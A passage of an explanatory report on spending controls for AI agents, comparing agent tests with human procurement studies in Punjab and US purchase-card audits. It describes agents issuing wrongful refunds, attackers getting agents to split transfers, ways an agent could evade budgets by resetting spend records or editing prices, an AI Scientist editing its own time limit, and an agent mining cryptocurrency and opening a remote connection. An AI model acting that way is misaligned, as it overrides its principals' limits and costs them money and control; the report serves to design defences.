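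Six models made ten attempts each in four set-ups. In the first, a single agent had every tool. In the second, a coordinating agent could pass work to any of four specialist agents, and in the third, only to the support specialist. In the fourth, an agent worked through a simulated version of Skilder. Software enforced the $500 cap only in this last set-up.

| Set-up | Cap enforced | Correct responses | Wrongful refunds |
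|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | No | 3 of 60 | 54 |
| Any of four specialists | No | 57 of 60 | 3 at most |
| Support specialist only | No | 54 of 60 | 6, each for $500 |
| Skilder | Yes | 48 of 60 | 9, each for $500 |

Only one attempted refund through Skilder exceeded $500, and the software blocked it. The test is therefore weak evidence that the cap would withstand repeated attempts, although the check itself is simple.

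The nine refunds through Skilder stayed within the cap but broke the policy, because the customer hadn't agreed to accept $500 instead of $1,200. One model, Qwen 3.5, issued seven of them. No attacker had planted instructions. The agents seem to have looked for something they could do for the customer within their limit.

The agents wrongly refunded $4,500 through Skilder, compared with $3,000 when only the support specialist was available and no software enforced the cap. In this test, the agents' judgement affected the loss more than the cap did. The cap matters when judgement fails completely, as with the single agent, whose 54 refunds came to $64,800 if all were for the full amount. But a cap on each call can't stop an agent from splitting a $1,200 refund into two of $500 and one of $200.

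The company also tested a rule that could have prevented the partial refunds. Before issuing a refund, an agent had to open a ticket and offer the customer first an extension and then a credit. Without enforcement, refunds came too early in 9 of 30 trials with a single agent, 18 of 30 with specialists and 5 of 30 with Skilder. When software checked the order of the steps, early refunds fell to zero with both Skilder and a single agent behind an ordinary gateway. The gateway set-up also completed the most tasks, 27 of 30, so a principal could enforce such a rule without buying Skilder's product. For the dataset agent, a similar check could refuse any payment towards a licence until the principal had approved it.

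### Splitting at an attacker's request

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attackers could mislead agents doing simulated financial work. One agent reviewed international bank transfers. Banks have to report large transfers to the authorities, and criminals sometimes split a transfer to avoid the report. One attack asked the agent to divide $50,000 into ten transfers of $5,000.

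In one recorded case, an attacker claimed to be running a harmless system test, and the agent agreed to split a transfer of 1,000,000 into ten parts. Yang and colleagues report that this attack worked every time. It probably doesn't work that reliably on all models, because success rates across the benchmark's 856 attacks ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% against Qwen3-Max. Attackers do better when they can try several methods, and at least one of eight methods succeeded for 26% of the weaknesses tested in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86% of those in Qwen3-Max.

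These results show that attackers can get agents to split payments, but they don't show how often agents would do so without an attacker. The agent in the transfer scenario had a tool made for splitting transfers, so it could split one with a single call. A principal can remove such a tool if the agent's work doesn't require it.

The best of three models used to screen messages detected 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. A cumulative limit doesn't depend on detecting the attack. If the software counts transfers together, ten transfers of $5,000 count as $50,000 whatever reason the attacker gives.

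### Spending what is available

Evidence that AI agents use up a budget because it is there, as public bodies often do at year-end, is limited and mixed.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions, a budget and a price list. For example, a local search cost 18 units and a deep-research tool cost 260. It tested GPT-5.4 with three budgets, one too small for deep research and two large enough. The larger budgets raised the model's use of the expensive option only from 0% to 3%. But on questions that cheap searches could answer, its spending rose with the stated budget. A larger budget may therefore lead to more small purchases, which a review threshold wouldn't catch.

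Other agents in the benchmark overspent. On questions that needed only a cheap search, Claude Sonnet exceeded its budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. An answer over budget counted as a failure, so the agents gained nothing by overspending. Poor control of spending is therefore a more likely explanation than gaming.

An exhausted budget doesn't prove waste either. In *Agent in a Bottle*, agents used up their allowance in 21 of 60 runs, and some of those agents did better work without the limit. Spending that rises with the budget while the quality of the work stays the same would be stronger evidence of waste.

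The placebo experiment by Nabi and colleagues gives little support for hiding the budget from an agent to keep it from spending more than it needs. Agents that knew their budget reached the limit in 229 of 544 runs, compared with 214 for agents given an unrelated sentence. But that limit was tight, so the agents had little to waste. Hiding a $300 budget from an agent that needs $270 could have a larger effect.

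### Changing the limit

An agent can get around software that reserves money before each call by raising its budget. It can also understate what it has spent, what it has reserved or what the next call could cost. For example, if an agent has spent $4.90 of a $5 budget and can reset its spending record to zero, it can spend almost another $5 without changing the budget. If it can edit the price list, it can make the next call appear cheaper than it is.

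The principal therefore has to prevent the agent from changing the spending record, the reservations and the price list, as well as the limit. If a gateway counts spending by session, the program that runs the agent should assign the session labels. An agent that could choose its own label could start a new session and get another $5 whenever the old session's budget ran out.

In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported an early documented case involving its AI Scientist, a system that designed and ran machine-learning experiments. When some experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by changing the code instead of making the experiments faster. No attacker was involved, and because editing code was part of its job, the system may have treated the limit as another setting to change. A limit enforced outside the code it could edit would have held whatever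 the system's reason.

Software faults can also let an agent change its budget, as the negative-transfer bug in Concordat would have done. Limits set at the card, wallet or model provider are safer because the agent normally can't edit the software that enforces them. This advantage is lost if the agent has the password to the principal's account there.

### Taking resources from elsewhere

An agent can also leave its limit unchanged and use resources that the limit doesn't count. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on Alibaba's ROME model, describes an agent that did this during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning across several training runs.

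The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. It also found from the logs that the agent had started the actions responsible. The agent had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access. Nobody had told it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them.

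The report attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning. The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent's own actions caused the traffic, but weaker evidence about why it took those actions, because mining didn't help with its tasks. The case also doesn't show that tight budgets lead agents to look for resources elsewhere, since the report doesn't describe a shortage of compute.

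The mining wouldn't have triggered a limit on tokens or payments. The company already had the processors, so the agent didn't need to buy anything, and the mining programs could run without further calls to the model. The firewall detected the problem because it monitored connections rather than spending. The principal needs a separate limit on the computing resources the agent's programs may use, and a record of processor time to compare with the time its tasks should take.

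Later models may be harder to catch. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This test result doesn't show that the model diverts compute in ordinary use, but it gives principals a reason to measure processor use from outside the agent, because a side task hidden from someone reading the agent's logs would still use processor time.

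## What happened when human organisations changed their spending rules

Human organisations provide the best evidence on whether a principal gets more for its money by letting the spender decide. This evidence includes a randomised experiment in which a government moved some authority from the officials who approve purchases to the officials who make them. Tests on AI agents don't answer this question, though they do show whether limits hold, whether reviewers notice bad requests and how agents get around the rules.

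### A randomised test in Punjab

*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. It covered 600 procurement officers across 26 districts who buy everyday supplies for public offices. Normally an officer chooses a seller and sends the paperwork to an accountant in a separate government office, who must approve the purchase before the seller is paid.

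The researchers divided the officers at random into four groups. One received more autonomy, one received performance pay for getting good value, one received both, and a control group received neither.

The autonomy treatment gave officers more cash for small purchases, which they could make without waiting for the accountant. For other purchases, the accountant could ask only for documents on a fixed list, and so couldn't keep sending officers back for more. Larger purchases still needed approval. The treatment therefore resembles the combined design, while the control group worked under something close to itemised approval.

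An officer can always pay less by buying worse goods, so lower prices alone would prove little. The researchers therefore collected detailed descriptions of common, standardised goods and compared the prices of items with the same features. They also used the features to estimate what each item would normally cost, as a measure of its quality. This measure would have fallen if officers had saved money by switching from thick paper to thin.

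Autonomy lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality, whereas performance pay had little effect overall.

If an officer with more autonomy pays $91 for what would otherwise cost $100, stricter approval rules have to prevent more than $9 of misuse per $100 to be worth keeping, even before counting the accountants' pay. If 1% of spending were misuse, a reviewer who caught all of it would prevent only $1 per $100. But prices and quality don't show whether an office needed the goods, since an officer could buy paper at a good price and still buy too much or take some home.

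### When the approver causes the problem

Giving officers autonomy saved more money where the accountant often held back approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay worked only where the accountant didn't cause delays. An officer who wants a bonus can look for a better price, but can't make the accountant approve the purchase. Sellers who expect to wait months for their money also have a reason to charge more.

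Bandiera and colleagues conclude that a spending system has to allow for the approver's interests and failings as well as the spender's. Malenko assumes that headquarters wants what is best for the company and that its full audit always finds the truth, so this problem doesn't arise in the model. A real approver may be slow or corrupt, or may expect more blame for approving a bad purchase than for delaying a good one.

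In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a plain-language account of the experiment, the researchers write that elaborate checking before payment "is probably doing more harm than good" in many places. They recommend more autonomy and rigorous audits after the purchase. They also warn that autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job, and that this effect could take longer to appear than the savings.

The Punjab finding applies most directly to companies where a finance or security department approves requests from other teams' agents, because that department loses little when a project waits. A principal who reviews her own agent's requests has less reason to let them pile up, since delays hurt her own work. A company can check how long each reviewer takes before it changes any rules. If one department holds most of the late requests, the finding suggests starting with that department.

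### What agencies buy in the last week of the year

More autonomy doesn't remove the pressure to use up a budget before it expires. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) examines purchasing by US federal agencies, which often lose money they haven't committed by the end of the financial year. The agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week before it.

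The surge doesn't prove waste, because a careful manager may hold money back for emergencies and then spend it on something useful if none has happened by late in the year. Liebman and Mahoney therefore also looked at the quality of information technology projects, which the government rates on cost, schedule and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer. Projects from the end of the year had substantially lower ratings.

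A low rating could mean that an agency bought something it didn't need, or that it bought something useful too hastily. Either would be a harm caused by the deadline. The ratings cover only large technology projects, so they don't show whether agencies also made worse purchases of furniture or fuel.

The Department of Justice had special permission to carry unused money over into later years. Liebman and Mahoney found no comparable year-end surge in its technology spending and no drop in quality. This agrees with Siemroth's prediction that carry-over reduces waste, but the evidence comes from a single agency that may have differed from the rest in other ways.

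These findings are evidence against budgets that expire, not against fixed budgets in general. A token allowance that resets on the first of each month is an expiring budget, and the people who manage the agents may be the ones who rush to use it. A team with $2,000 of unused credit on the 30th has a reason to start agents on work it wouldn't otherwise pay for, even if the balance doesn't affect how the agents behave.

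Slow approval can cause a similar rush. If an approver holds requests until near the end of the year, as some accountants in Punjab did, purchases bunch together no matter how early the spender asked.

### Small purchases on government cards

The US federal purchase card rules of 2005 and 2006 were a human version of the combined design. Federal employees have used the cards since the late 1980s to buy goods directly from sellers. The rules made the card the preferred way to pay for purchases under $2,500, which didn't require competing quotes. An agency could also give a cardholder one blanket authorisation for routine purchases and review them afterwards, so many small purchases needed no separate approval.

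*Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that purchases above $2,500 made up about 3% of transactions and 44% of the money spent. The dataset agent's one claim out of a possible 31 has almost the same proportions, so the example is less artificial than it may look.

The General Services Administration, which runs the card programme, estimated that the cards saved about $1.8 billion a year compared with paper-based purchasing, or about a tenth of what employees spent with them. However, the agency has a reason to make the programme look good.

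GAO took a random sample of purchases over $50 and another of purchases over $2,500. It asked agencies to prove that someone had authorised each purchase and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. The table shows the estimated share that failed.

| Check | Purchases over $50 | Purchases over $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Proper authorisation | 15% | 35% |
| Independent receipt | 34% | 30% |
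| At least one of the two | 41% | 48% |

Large purchases faced a stricter test, because the cardholder also had to obtain competing quotes or explain why none were necessary. Of the 34 large purchases that failed on authorisation, ten lacked evidence of competition. Without those ten, the failure rate would be about 25%, still above 15%. However, the samples were small enough that chance could explain the difference.

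The card evidently did not enforce the extra rules for large purchases, since it still worked when an employee had not obtained the quotes. Software can withhold an AI agent's payment until the approval exists, as Concordat withheld changes to airline bookings. The purchase-card audit is therefore better evidence about rules that depend on people following them than about thresholds that software enforces.

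Most of these failures needn't involve misuse either. A cardholder who loses a signed delivery note fails the test even if the office needed the goods and received them. GAO says that it couldn't determine how much fraud or waste there was across the government. It did find individual cases, partly by searching for suspicious sellers, split purchases and year-end spending:

- A postmaster charged two internet dating services to his card for 15 months. They were the only charges on his monthly statements, and the Postal Service authorised and paid every one.
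- An employee of the Department of Agriculture paid more than $642,000 to her live-in boyfriend over six years. The department found out only when a whistleblower reported her.
- Another employee of that department paid for a Toyota Land Cruiser with three cheques, because its price exceeded the limit for one.
- An employee of the Department of Homeland Security asked a colleague for two "higher priced" quotes, so that the colleague's preferred seller would look like the cheapest.

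The car purchase is a real example of the splitting that would get the dataset agent's $120 licence past a $50 threshold. The quotes show a different weakness. The reviewer would see all the right documents, but the person who wanted the purchase had chosen them. An agent asked to justify a purchase could likewise search for expensive alternatives to compare it with.

GAO also tried to locate 1,058 items that employees had bought with the cards, such as computers and cameras. Agencies couldn't account for 458 of them (43%). The auditors didn't choose the items at random, so this percentage isn't an estimate for all purchases. The way agencies track their property may also be partly to blame.

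### What auditors found later

The White House budget office revised its guidance in 2009, and Congress passed a law on card abuse in 2012. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) then examined 300 of the more than 17 million small purchases made in the 2014 financial year. It estimated that 22% lacked complete approval documents, but found little evidence of improper or potentially fraudulent purchases. A targeted search of high-risk purchases found no improper ones.

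The fall from 41% to 22% doesn't measure improvement, because the two audits covered different purchases and applied different tests. The earlier audit included large purchases and required proof of independent receipt, while the later one covered only small purchases and checked only their approval documents. A sample of 300 can also miss rare misuse. Even if none had been fraudulent, the true rate could have been as high as 1%, or about 170,000 purchases a year.

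FEDweek's *IG council calls for tighter controls over purchase cards* describes another review, in which internal watchdogs at 20 agencies checked about 1,200 purchases from the six months to March 2017. They chose these from the riskiest quarter of potentially improper purchases. They found that 501 broke the rules, but found no evidence of fraud. Hatch (2019), in *Government Charge Card Abuse*, a background report for Congress, lists weak internal controls among the risks that auditors cited most often.

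Letting employees make small purchases on their own therefore seems to have led to many incomplete records and some serious, long-running misuse, but the later audits showed little sign of widespread fraud. For a principal, this supports leaving small purchases to the spender, provided someone reads the statements.

### How an AI agent differs from an official

An AI agent can lose money much faster than a cardholder. The employee who took $642,000 over six years averaged about $290 a day. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report ran up about $50,000 in less than an hour, and at that rate it would have passed $642,000 within 13 hours. Audits after the purchase, which the Punjab researchers recommend, suit a spender who can do only limited damage before an audit. An agent also needs a hard limit, set at an amount the principal can afford to lose between audits.

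Copies of one agent can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cardholders each have an independent 1% chance of making a $300 error. Together they will lose about $3,000, and very rarely more than $6,000. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an agent read the same misleading web page, which has a 1% chance of fooling the model and causing every copy to make the $300 error. The principal has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $300,000. The average loss is the same, but a very large loss is far more likely. Real copies see different material, so their errors won't coincide perfectly, but the principal still needs a limit on what all the copies can spend together.

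However, shared errors are easier to correct. After finding one, the principal can search every other copy's records for it and fix all the copies with one change to their instructions or software. The US government had about 300,000 purchase-card accounts in 2006, and no single correction could change how all the cardholders behaved.

Agents can also keep better records. The most common failure among purchases over $50 was missing proof that someone other than the buyer had received the goods. The software that runs an agent can record each request, approval and payment automatically, which would supply much of the paperwork that auditors found missing. But a complete log helps only if a person or a program examines it. The postmaster's dating charges were on his statements all along. Reviewers of AI agents also tire as requests accumulate.

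The log isn't independent proof of delivery either if it contains only the agent's own report. For the dataset, a separate program could confirm that each recording arrived, that the file opens and that the principal doesn't already own it. This check would serve the same purpose as the second signature on a delivery note, and would catch all six duplicates if it ran before payment.

The human studies hardly cover the risk of hostile instructions. An official may take a bribe or believe a dishonest seller, but a sentence hidden in an invoice doesn't normally make her send money to a stranger. The attacks in *FinVault* got agents to split transfers, and an attacker can repeat a successful method on every agent that reads the same page. The Punjab researchers worried that autonomy would attract dishonest officials, but with AI agents, the ability to pay without approval could attract attackers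 instead. The 9% saving is therefore a poor guide to the value of autonomy when agents buy from unfamiliar websites.

An agent also has no career to lose and no legal liability. A court sentenced the employee who took the $642,000 to 21 months in prison and ordered her to repay all of it, but an agent can't go to prison or repay anything. Punishment doesn't always restrain people either, as the postmaster repaid just over $1,100 and faced no disciplinary action.

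The Punjab experiment tested only the addition of a bonus. Officers in every group already had jobs and reputations to protect, so the weak effect of performance pay doesn't show that a spender's incentives matter little. The experiment also can't show how well autonomy works for a spender without a job or reputation to protect.
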